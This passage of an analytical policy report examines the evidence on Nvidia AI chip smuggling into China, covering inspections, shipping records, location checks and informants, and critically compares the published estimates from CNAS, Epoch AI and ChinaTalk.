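A later discovery about Moonshot concerns different chips. Bloomberg found filings with Beijing regulators showing that Moonshot signed a contract in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300s. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*, the filings placed the servers in China and valued them at $64.8 million. Moonshot had already released K3 in July, so it can't have used these servers to train the model. The value is also odd, because at about $2 million each, the servers would cost seven times as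 much as the H100 servers in the Earthmade case. Newer chips, a black-market premium or extra equipment might explain some of the difference, or the filings might be wrong. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes their accuracy.

### What a congressional committee adds

Congressional committees can demand documents from companies, but their reports also draw on news stories, and the mix can vary within a single report. The House Select Committee on China announced *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) in April as a new investigation. The report's chapter on access to American AI models includes material that OpenAI gave the committee and the committee's own study of websites that resell such access. The chapter on chip smuggling has ten endnotes, of which five cite Justice Department press releases, four cite news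 stories and one cites a think tank. An official who has already read the court files and the press should not count that chapter as new evidence.

Retelling also introduced errors. The House Select Committee on China writes that prosecutors indicted the three Super Micro defendants for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Like some early press reports, it confuses the value of the purchases with that of the diverted goods. The committee also describes The Information's story and then immediately writes that the unnamed official "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of the chips. A reader could easily conclude that the government had confirmed the whole story, including the smuggling.

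The committee's letter to the Commerce Secretary in January 2026 was more useful, because it quoted records it had obtained from Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* reports that these records showed Nvidia's staff giving DeepSeek technical help in 2024. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use at the time and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer. Nvidia replied that China's military has plenty of domestic chips and doesn't need American ones, but this does not contradict the records.

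The letter quotes Nvidia's internal reporting that DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours to train. DeepSeek had already published that figure, in the same words, in its December 2024 technical report. Nvidia's records are good evidence of the help Nvidia gave, but their training-time figure probably just repeats DeepSeek's.

The committee also wants new laws, including one requiring location checks on exported chips, so it has a reason to describe smuggling as large and growing. That motive doesn't justify dismissing its documents. It makes sense to start with the endnotes of such a report and focus on the material the committee obtained by subpoena or request.

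### What keeps the evidence secret

Agencies classify reports mainly to protect how they obtained the information. If two brokers learn that American officials can read their messages, they will change phones, and the agency will lose access to what they write next. For this reason, BIS normally needs the collecting agency's permission before it shares a report with anyone else. A customs officer in Singapore may therefore be asked to inspect a warehouse without being told why, and will have no evidence to show a local judge who asks for the reason.

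US export records are confidential because they show what companies are shipping, to whom and at what price, which competitors would want to know. US law bars the public release of export declarations and licence applications unless officials decide that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask for licensing records, but usually can't publish what companies submitted in confidence. Outside researchers therefore have to piece together shipments from foreign customs data, even when the US government has a better record of the first leg of the journey.

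Officials also stay silent about open investigations. Prosecutors are not allowed to reveal what happens before a grand jury, and they don't want to alert suspects. As a result, an honest supplier may keep selling to a company under investigation because nobody is allowed to tell it to stop.

How much of the secret evidence the accused can see depends on the type of proceeding. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but it may have to guess which classified report it needs to rebut. In a civil case, the judge can order BIS to prepare an unclassified summary. In a criminal trial, a summary can replace a classified document only if the defendant can mount about as good a defence with it as with the original. If no summary meets that test and the government still won't release the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to rely on invoices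 and bank records and leave out the best intelligence. When a public case is weak, the government may have stronger secret evidence, but an official who hasn't seen that evidence can't assume it exists.

### Ways round secrecy, and what they cost

The government can publish a summary of its intelligence with the sources removed. Chung wants exporters to get summaries of how shell companies are named, where smugglers route chips, and how they buy them. He cites early 2022, when American warnings about Russia's plans to attack Ukraine weakened Russian disinformation and rallied allies.

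Within weeks, everyone could see whether those warnings of a Russian invasion were right. A claim that a reseller diverted servers may never be tested so publicly, and a summary of the intelligence omits the details readers would need to check it. Smugglers can also read the summary. If BIS publishes a list of suspicious naming patterns, they will name their next shell company differently. Summaries are probably most useful when they describe methods that smugglers would find hard to change, such as relying on a few ports or banks.

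Someone with a security clearance could also read the file and report whether the evidence supports the public claim. This could be an inspector general, a judge, or a cleared lawyer for the accused company. To be useful, the reviewer would also have to state how many independent origins the evidence has, whether any agency disagreed, and which parts of the claim it covers. For the DeepSeek remark, one sentence on whether the government had evidence of smuggling or only of Blackwell use would have prevented much of the confusion. But clearances take time, the reviewer sees only what the agencies hand over, and a cleared lawyer may not be able to tell the client what the accusation is. Foreign governments might also give little weight to an American reviewer's findings.

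Intelligence can also serve as a lead. An agency tells BIS which invoice to look for, BIS obtains it from the supplier, and the invoice supports the case by itself. Chung's detailees would make this easier. The method works only where a record exists and BIS can obtain it. Defence lawyers may also reasonably ask why investigators looked for that invoice.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the evidence without secret information, as Unemployment Labs did. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Chinese contract awards, including one for four A100s for a state-owned telecoms research institute. C4ADS traced the supplier through company records. Anyone can repeat the work, and a regulator can show the results to the accused company or to Malaysia. But this purchase is tiny, like most in Chinese tenders.

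Private research can be secret too. For an investigation in November 2026, The New York Times combined company filings with a confidential analysis by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies. Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips* recounts that the newspaper traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies linked to a Megaspeed executive's family or associates. The research didn't establish whether China's military had used the data centres involved. Readers can check the filings, but they have to trust Strider's analysis, much as they would a government agency's.

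Reporting can also destroy a source. After Bloomberg asked Moonshot about the filings on the B300 servers, the documents no longer mentioned the company. Chinese developers who have read about the fingerprint method can probably defeat it by generating a model's starting numbers on an older chip. The method never worked on models whose weights stay private. Anyone who finds a useful Chinese filing should save a dated copy before contacting the company named in it.

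## Inspections, shipping records, company data and tips

BIS can also collect evidence itself. It can inspect servers, check shipping records, trace a buyer's owners or take tips from people such as warehouse workers. Officials can usually show this evidence to a judge or a foreign government, which they can seldom do with an intercepted message. But smugglers know these methods and can prepare for many of them.

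### What an inspector confirms

An end-use check begins at a desk. BIS analysts search shipping and licence records for risky shipments and ask the exporter for the invoice, the transport documents and a description of the goods. BIS then arranges a visit with the US embassy and the host government, and an officer compares what is on the site with the papers. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, gives the three possible ratings:

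- **Favourable:** the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the regulations require.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a breach, such as goods that have gone to someone else.
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

Both smugglers and honest firms that have moved office can get an unverified rating, which is easy to mistake for a failed inspection. According to the findings of a bill in Congress, reproduced by congress.wiki, inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists wrongly. Of the 676 checks in the Russia audit, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 6% that were unfavourable can't serve as a base rate, because analysts had picked shipments that looked risky and some favourable ratings may have been wrong.

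### How many checks BIS can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after delivery. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, so AI chips account for only part of it.

Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were only 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at roughly 135 checks each per year. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS head Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau now had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, and that his staff had more cases and leads than they could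 handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

Some planned checks never happen. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks over five years, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well BIS covers the risky ones. More worrying, BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its system, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Managers learned of this only from the auditors. BIS had also failed to add the Chinese companies from 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list.

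The paperwork can be incomplete even when an officer visited. In the Russia audit, 111 of 157 files lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence, and for seven checks the staff couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's report. An official who relies on an old favourable rating should ask for the photographs and serial numbers that support it.

The fact that a company has never been inspected isn't evidence that it can be trusted, because the choice of targets is partly luck. To choose targets, one BIS analyst searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None of the analysts did a risk assessment for their region.

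A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress the date, place and outcome of certain checks, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (2025). The requirement covers companies on certain US control lists, including the Entity List, and companies in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It doesn't cover a reseller in Malaysia that isn't on one of those lists.

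### What a passed inspection is worth

Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants used some of the same replica servers for the manufacturer's own audit and then for a Commerce Department inspection. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that Sun allegedly lied to the visiting official. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the indictment states that the inspector never saw the real servers because they were already in China. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it succeeded.

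An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers confirms only that boxes with the right labels are present. A pass should reassure officials less when more smugglers could also get one. Suppose officials put the chance that a buyer diverts servers at 20%, and that 90% of honest buyers pass. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 3% if 10% of diverters could pass, but only to about 12% if half could. These percentages are invented, but they show why officials should record the inspection method alongside the rating.

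Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the company's representatives in advance and check their credentials on arrival, test that the equipment works, and look for tampered labels. The best test is to switch a server on and check the chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it, which a fake label can't reproduce. It also makes sense to ask why servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each are still in boxes months after delivery. Some buyers will have a good answer, such as a delayed data centre, which an inspector can check by visiting the building site.

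Inspectors don't have to check every server if they choose which ones to see themselves, on the day. If 10% of a buyer's servers are missing and an inspector asks to see 20 chosen at random from the delivery list, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With five servers it is 41%. The same arithmetic applies to the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS would name particular chips by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or another official office. Data centres already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056, so a few requests shouldn't disrupt them much. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip.

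Even a perfect inspection shows only where the servers are that day. They may be moved the following week, so officials also need shipping records.

### Shipping papers

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent files an electronic declaration describing the shipment. The airline issues an air waybill, or the shipping line issues a bill of lading, which describes the cargo and the parties involved. The destination warehouse should have a record of what arrived. An investigator can compare these documents with the purchase order and the licence. If the order and the waybill list 27 servers but the warehouse received 20, the companies involved need to account for the other seven.

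Weight is a useful check because people who falsify a shipment's description sometimes forget to make the weight match. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 27 similar machines should weigh around 3.5 tonnes before packing. If the waybill lists 27 such servers at 600 kg, the shipment must be something else.

The main weakness of shipping papers is that the shipper describes the cargo, and customs officers open very few crates. The American declaration covers only the journey out of the United States, so if a buyer in Malaysia sends the servers on to China, any papers for that journey will be in Malaysia or China. Many of Nvidia's chips never pass through the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them and other Asian factories build them into servers.

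BIS also has trouble using the records it holds. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, BIS's case system can't merge data from several sources, and its search tools can't filter shipments by red flags. Analysts work through millions of transactions with manual searches and spreadsheets, a job a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack."

### Comparing two countries' trade figures

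When one country exports something, another should record its arrival. Suppose Malaysia reports sending $900 million of servers to Thailand in a year, and Thailand reports receiving $300 million. The missing $600 million might have gone to China. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, so the Thai figure should be slightly higher than the Malaysian one. This makes the shortfall harder to dismiss.

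But the gap could have several innocent explanations. Some servers may have arrived after the end of the year, or Thai customs may have filed them under another code. The six-digit product codes that most countries share don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so a change in office equipment trade can hide or create a gap.

Other countries' export figures are especially hard to compare with China's import figures, because China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, even if they came from somewhere else. If a server made in Taiwan were sent to China from Malaysia, Malaysia would record an export to China, but China would record an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's recorded exports to China will therefore differ from China's recorded imports from Malaysia even if every shipment was legal.

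Matching export and import totals don't rule out smuggling, because a smuggler who declares servers as office equipment at both borders creates no difference between the totals. Comparing them is most useful for deciding which country to ask for individual customs declarations.

### The Singapore figure

The best-known misread number in this field is Nvidia's revenue from Singapore, which the company recorded by billing address. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore but explained that shipments there came to less than 2% of its total revenue. At least $21 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore was therefore for goods that Nvidia sent elsewhere. Multinational companies often handle invoices for a whole region in one office.

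Officials should check whether a sales figure refers to the billing address, the shipping address, or the place where the chips are used. Nvidia's accounts covered billing and shipping addresses but could not show where the chips ended up.

Singapore still deserves attention, because even 1% of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $1.3 billion. Some of that would have been gaming cards and other products, but at $281,000 a server, the price in the Earthmade case, $1.3 billion would buy more than 4,600 servers.

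### Who owns the buyer, and what it says it does

Investigators usually start with the company register in the buyer's country, which may list the buyer's directors, shareholders and address. If a shareholder is a company, they look up its shareholders too, and continue until they reach a person, a government or a register that doesn't disclose further owners. Then they compare the names with the Entity List and other sanctions lists. Ownership can decide whether a sale was legal, because the licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese parent, even if those companies are outside China.

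An ownership trail can end with someone who holds shares on behalf of somebody else. Owners are also hard to identify by name, since thousands of people may share a Chinese name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. Commercial databases make the search much faster, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with old or incomplete data can miss a carefully hidden owner. Finding no Chinese owner is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one in a filing.

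Regulators can quickly check when a buyer was incorporated and what premises it uses. A company that is eight weeks old, shares an office with 300 others and wants to buy $40 million worth of servers warrants further questions. But property and data-centre developers often set up a new company for each project, and many small firms use an accountant's address, so these signs are common among honest buyers too.

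Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, described two ways smugglers might buy chips on a large scale. They could set up many shell companies that each place small orders with distributors, or they could run a real cloud company with real customers and send a large part of its chips to China. Checks on a company's age and premises could catch some of the shells but would probably miss the cloud company, which would have an office, staff and a data centre to show visitors.

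Comparing a buyer's purchases with its declared business is more promising for a company like that. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer with 1,000 of these servers needs roughly 10 megawatts, plus cooling. If its data centre has a supply of two megawatts, most of the servers must be somewhere else or switched off.

Company-1, the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro indictment, shows how large the mismatch could be. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that it accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. At $281,000 to $500,000 a server, its $2.5 billion of purchases would come to 5,000 to 9,000 machines, which would need roughly 50 to 90 megawatts. The leases in this case were allegedly fake, so it's better to get the power figure from the electricity company or the landlord than from the buyer.

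Power figures can also be misleading, because a company may buy servers before its building is ready or put them in someone else's data centre. The company should be able to say where the servers are, so that an inspector can visit.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume somebody can check where chips are after the sale, but provide no way to do so. One proposed solution uses the chip's network connection. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message from a known location. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

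Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because the message has to go there and back:

**maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. The chip is at most 400 km away, or 600 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip was therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland when it replied.

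A reply after 25 milliseconds would be much less useful, because the chip could be up to 2,500 km away. That range includes Hainan, but the chip could also be in Johor on a slow connection, so a long delay never proves that a chip has moved. To show that the chip was in China, officials would need a fast reply to a nearby landmark. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hong Kong, for example, would put the chip within 200 km of the city.

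Smugglers can delay a chip's reply, which stops officials from clearing the chip but can't make it look closer. Avellar and Grunewald also worry about fast private fibre lines, which could fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Using the physical limit, as in the calculation above, mostly removes that problem. It wouldn't help if someone took control of a landmark and falsified its measurements, or extracted a chip's key and used it to answer from another device.

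The method can't track chips in a crate or a warehouse, because they have to be running and online to respond. It also can't detect renting, so a chip in Johor passes the test even if a Beijing company is using it over the internet.

The cost of location checks looks small next to Nvidia's profits. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. But Nvidia describes its software as opt-in, and Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that nobody yet used the method for export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips, had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously that March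 and was still under consideration when they wrote.

A missing reply is stronger evidence of smuggling when the checks are compulsory. While they are voluntary, many law-abiding operators won't install the software in their data centres, so a missing reply is hardly evidence at all. If the law required every exported chip to respond once a week and a thousand failed to, that would be a very good reason to send an inspector.

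### Ten methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying that buyers comply with the controls:

| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Random return requests | High | No |
| Location checks by reply delay | High | No |
| Inspections through fixed video cameras | Medium | Something similar |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Something similar |
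| Thorough checks on a customer's identity and owners | Medium | Yes |
| Independent audits of those customer checks | Medium | Something similar |
| Audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies | Medium | No |
| Export document checks | Low | Something similar |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Something similar |

The paper presents these ratings as its own judgements, and nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers. A method rated "high" would be hard for shell companies, professional brokers and state-backed buyers to evade, while a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat one rated "low".

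The high rating for on-site inspections looks generous given the replica servers, which Avellar and Grunewald themselves discuss. The rating is reasonable if the inspector chooses the servers and switches them on, but a visit in which the inspector only reads labels in a warehouse probably deserves "medium" at best. The two other high ratings are for methods with no track record in export control, so people may still find unexpected ways to cheat.

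Methods with low ratings can still be useful. Checking documents and business records is cheap, and BIS can do it for far more buyers than it can visit. A mismatch between a buyer's purchases and its electricity supply is a good reason to inspect a site, though it doesn't prove smuggling. Video is useful for cases that need more than a records check but less than a visit, as long as the auditor guards against faked footage, for instance by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

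### Tips, rewards and confessions

A tip is often the least expensive way to learn of a scheme, and investigators can use it to work out which invoice to ask for. A warehouse worker who watched someone glue stickers onto a dummy server knows something that all ten of these methods may miss. But it is hard to get people to come forward when they could lose their jobs, or worse.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would have BIS pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. If a $50 million server sale brought the maximum civil penalty, the informant would receive at least $10 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Officials can't promise these rewards unless the bill becomes law. The Treasury already has a reward programme for tips about money laundering and sanctions, and it may cover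 some smuggling cases.

A reward also gives people a reason to exaggerate. An invented story should earn nothing, because payment depends on a penalty, but sending one in takes almost no effort. BIS already has more leads than it can handle, so a reward programme without extra staff to sort the tips might only add to the backlog.

Paying informants a share of the fine favours tips about companies that can pay. An informant might become rich by reporting an American server maker but would get nothing for reporting a Malaysian shell company with no money, even if the shell company had sent more chips to China. The money would also come slowly, since the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General says BIS cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. A fixed payment for information that leads to a seizure might work better for warehouse staff and drivers abroad.

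Companies can also report themselves. Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, a voluntary disclosure counts in a company's favour, and deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against it. A disclosure is strong evidence that the reported violation happened but much weaker evidence that there were no others. The company's own lawyers usually decide how far back to look and whose messages to read, and they may find it convenient to blame an employee who has already left.

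Officials can judge the value of a disclosure partly by its timing. If a company reports a customer before the servers ship, as Nvidia and Super Micro reportedly did with the Thai order, BIS has a chance to stop the sale. A company that confesses a week after receiving a subpoena may only be admitting what it expects investigators to find.

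## Research estimates of how many chips were smuggled

An invoice or inspection concerns one buyer, but officials who set enforcement budgets or decide which countries need new rules also want to know how many smuggled chips reach China in total. Nobody has counted them, so the best-known public estimates start from the cases reporters and prosecutors found and use assumptions to add the cases they missed.

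The researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, giving each uncertain quantity, such as the number of dealers, a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. That range covers only the uncertainties the researchers thought to include, so the true number could easily lie outside it.

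### Dealers, cloud companies and online listings

In their June 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,000 to 770,000.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers abroad and send them on to China. They estimated this route by multiplying the number of dealers by each dealer's average sales. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 dealers, and Grunewald and Fist's own search found a similar number. They thought the true number could be half or double that, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed average sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per dealer. Middle values of 75 dealers, each selling 130 chips a month, give 117,000 chips a year. The lowest values give about 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million.

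In the second route, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and diverts some of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that between one and ten companies did this, that each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, and that each diverted 40% to 99% of them. They had much less evidence for these numbers. The upper limit of 100,000, for example, is a guess at how many chips a company could order without getting into the news. The 99% looks high, because they themselves argue that a company that diverted too many chips would attract suspicion by how little power its data centre used.

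They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong. The median therefore depends mainly on the estimate for the dealers. That weighting looks less reliable now, because the two largest alleged cases, Super Micro's and Megaspeed's, each involve one company placing very large orders. But many of the chips in those cases are 2025 models, so the estimate for 2024 could still be about right.

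Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for H100s and H200s, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one site stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or 98,400 chips. That is close to the paper's figure of 100,000, but it relies on stock claims from a few sellers, and several sellers may have been offering the same goods. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

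The researchers sometimes word their conclusions more strongly than their model supports. In one passage they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not. Only the second claim fits their estimated range, which starts at 17,000. Their mistake about Nvidia's Singapore revenue doesn't affect the estimate, because their model doesn't use that figure.

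In October 2023, the same two researchers had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate was 11 times as high. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on what reporters happen to have found, but it doesn't prove the first one wrong, because nobody knows the true number. The researchers also warn that they concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated how hard it is.

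### Epoch AI's table of alleged cases

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

The first step was a table of chips that smugglers had allegedly diverted, or that had gone missing:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
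|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 | 6% |
| Eight other cases | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5% |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

The rows don't add up exactly because the large entries are rounded. The conversion to H100-equivalents matters a lot for the two biggest cases. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equal about 140,000 H100s (40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000).

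The evidence behind the rows varies. In the Super Micro row, Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion of servers bought by the unnamed Company-1, although prosecutors identified only $510 million worth that reached China. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 141,000. The Megaspeed row counts chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit. The Aperia and Li Ming rows total $390 million, the sum in the Singapore fraud case, and those servers may never have reached China.

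Epoch AI acknowledges that the true number could be higher or lower than 282,000. Some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, but the table also leaves out undiscovered schemes.

### How much depends on the detection rate

To get from the table to a total, Epoch AI makes two kinds of adjustment. It reduces the alleged figure to allow for false or failed cases, and then divides by the detection rate. If authorities and journalists notice one smuggled chip in four, the true total is four times what they know about. In simplified form:

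**total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate**

Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of reports is 80%, and 282,000 × 0.8 is 225,600. Its middle value for the detection rate is about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. The first row below uses the table of cases as it stands, and the other rows change what counts as an alleged chip:

| What the alleged total includes | H100-equivalents alleged | Result at 10% detection | At 25% | At 80% |
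|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in full | 282,000 | 2.26 million | 902,000 | 282,000 |
| Three-quarters of Super Micro, half of Megaspeed | 190,000 | 1.52 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| Three-quarters of Super Micro, no Megaspeed | 134,000 | 1.07 million | 430,000 | 134,000 |
| Only $510 million of Super Micro, no Megaspeed | 57,000 | 460,000 | 180,000 | 57,000 |

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled varies by a factor of eight depending on the detection rate, and by a factor of five depending on how two companies are treated.

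The middle result in the first row is 902,000, but the median that Epoch AI published for this method is about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from extra discounts for the two big cases. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The second row uses the midpoints of those ranges, three-quarters of the servers and half of the chips, which lowers the result to 610,000. Discounts for the smaller cases, and the way the simulation combines lopsided ranges, probably account for the rest.

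Epoch AI also gives inconsistent upper limits for the detection rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. For the full table, a rate of 60% leads to a total of 376,000 and a rate of 80% to 282,000. The choice hardly affects the median, but it does matter for the low end of the estimate.

Epoch AI drew the 25% figure from outside chip smuggling, basing it partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, arguing that officials can detect shipments they didn't stop, because a repeat offender's records often reveal earlier ones. The Super Micro indictment supports this, since it describes purchases over two years. But the argument works best for companies that American investigators can reach, and a dealer in Shenzhen who keeps few records may never appear in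 the evidence they collect.

Tax authorities can find out what they usually miss by auditing people chosen at random. BIS could do something similar for chips if it had a register of owners. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If BIS picked 1,000 chips at random from around the world and 30 of their owners couldn't produce them, the missing share would probably be between 2% and 4%, whereas Epoch AI's published range is equivalent to roughly 1% to 7%. BIS would still have to investigate the missing chips, since some would be lost or broken, but it could learn more from 1,000 checks than from any reworking of the press reports.

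### The estimate from the Chinese market

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the selling side, multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each sold. For 2024 it used Grunewald and Fist's ranges. For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much bigger sellers during the months when the US government restricted the H20, because the Financial Times had found one that sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

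Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using these sellers. Epoch AI guessed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through the market, and raised its estimate to cover the rest. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the higher median of 700,000 than to the case-based 530,000, because the simulation averages individual results rather than medians, and very high results pull the averages up. For example, suppose each method is equally likely to produce 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so each has a median of 500,000. If you average each of the nine possible pairs, the median of those averages is 650,000.

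Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. In the same example, each method has a one-in-three chance of producing 300,000, but both do so only one time in nine. For the same reason, the lower end of Epoch AI's blend, 290,000, is above the lower end of either method's range.

### ChinaTalk's estimate

The third estimate, also published in April 2026, is from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Its median is 452,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

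For 2024, ChinaTalk used Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100. But they assumed that about a third were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's power. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 gave a median estimate of 240,000 smuggled chips before the Super Micro charges and 312,000 after them, so a single indictment raised the estimate by 30%. ChinaTalk warns readers not to take the result "as gospel".

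ChinaTalk also estimated that Chinese companies have access to AI computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including chips they rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk analyst reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI models need. This agreement gives some support to the total but is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, which makes up only a sixth of it. If the smuggled amount were half of ChinaTalk's estimate, the total would fall by just 8%.

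Readers should check what total a percentage is based on. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the computing power inside China, a total that excludes chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The lower end of its range would be about a fifth, and the upper end more than half. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* repeated the one-third figure and the possible majority but left out the lower estimate of a fifth.

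### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

Epoch AI points out that its median lies well within the other groups' ranges, and that their medians lie within its range. Such overlap is very likely when one of the ranges runs from 17,000 to 770,000.

The estimates also share many of their inputs. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI's market estimate for 2024 uses their ranges, which depend heavily on the Journal's count of about 70 dealers. If half of those dealers had nothing to sell, all three 2024 estimates would be too high. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both rely on the Super Micro case and the Financial Times's report of $1 billion in sales. Epoch AI acknowledges that Grunewald and Fist's work strongly inspired its market model.

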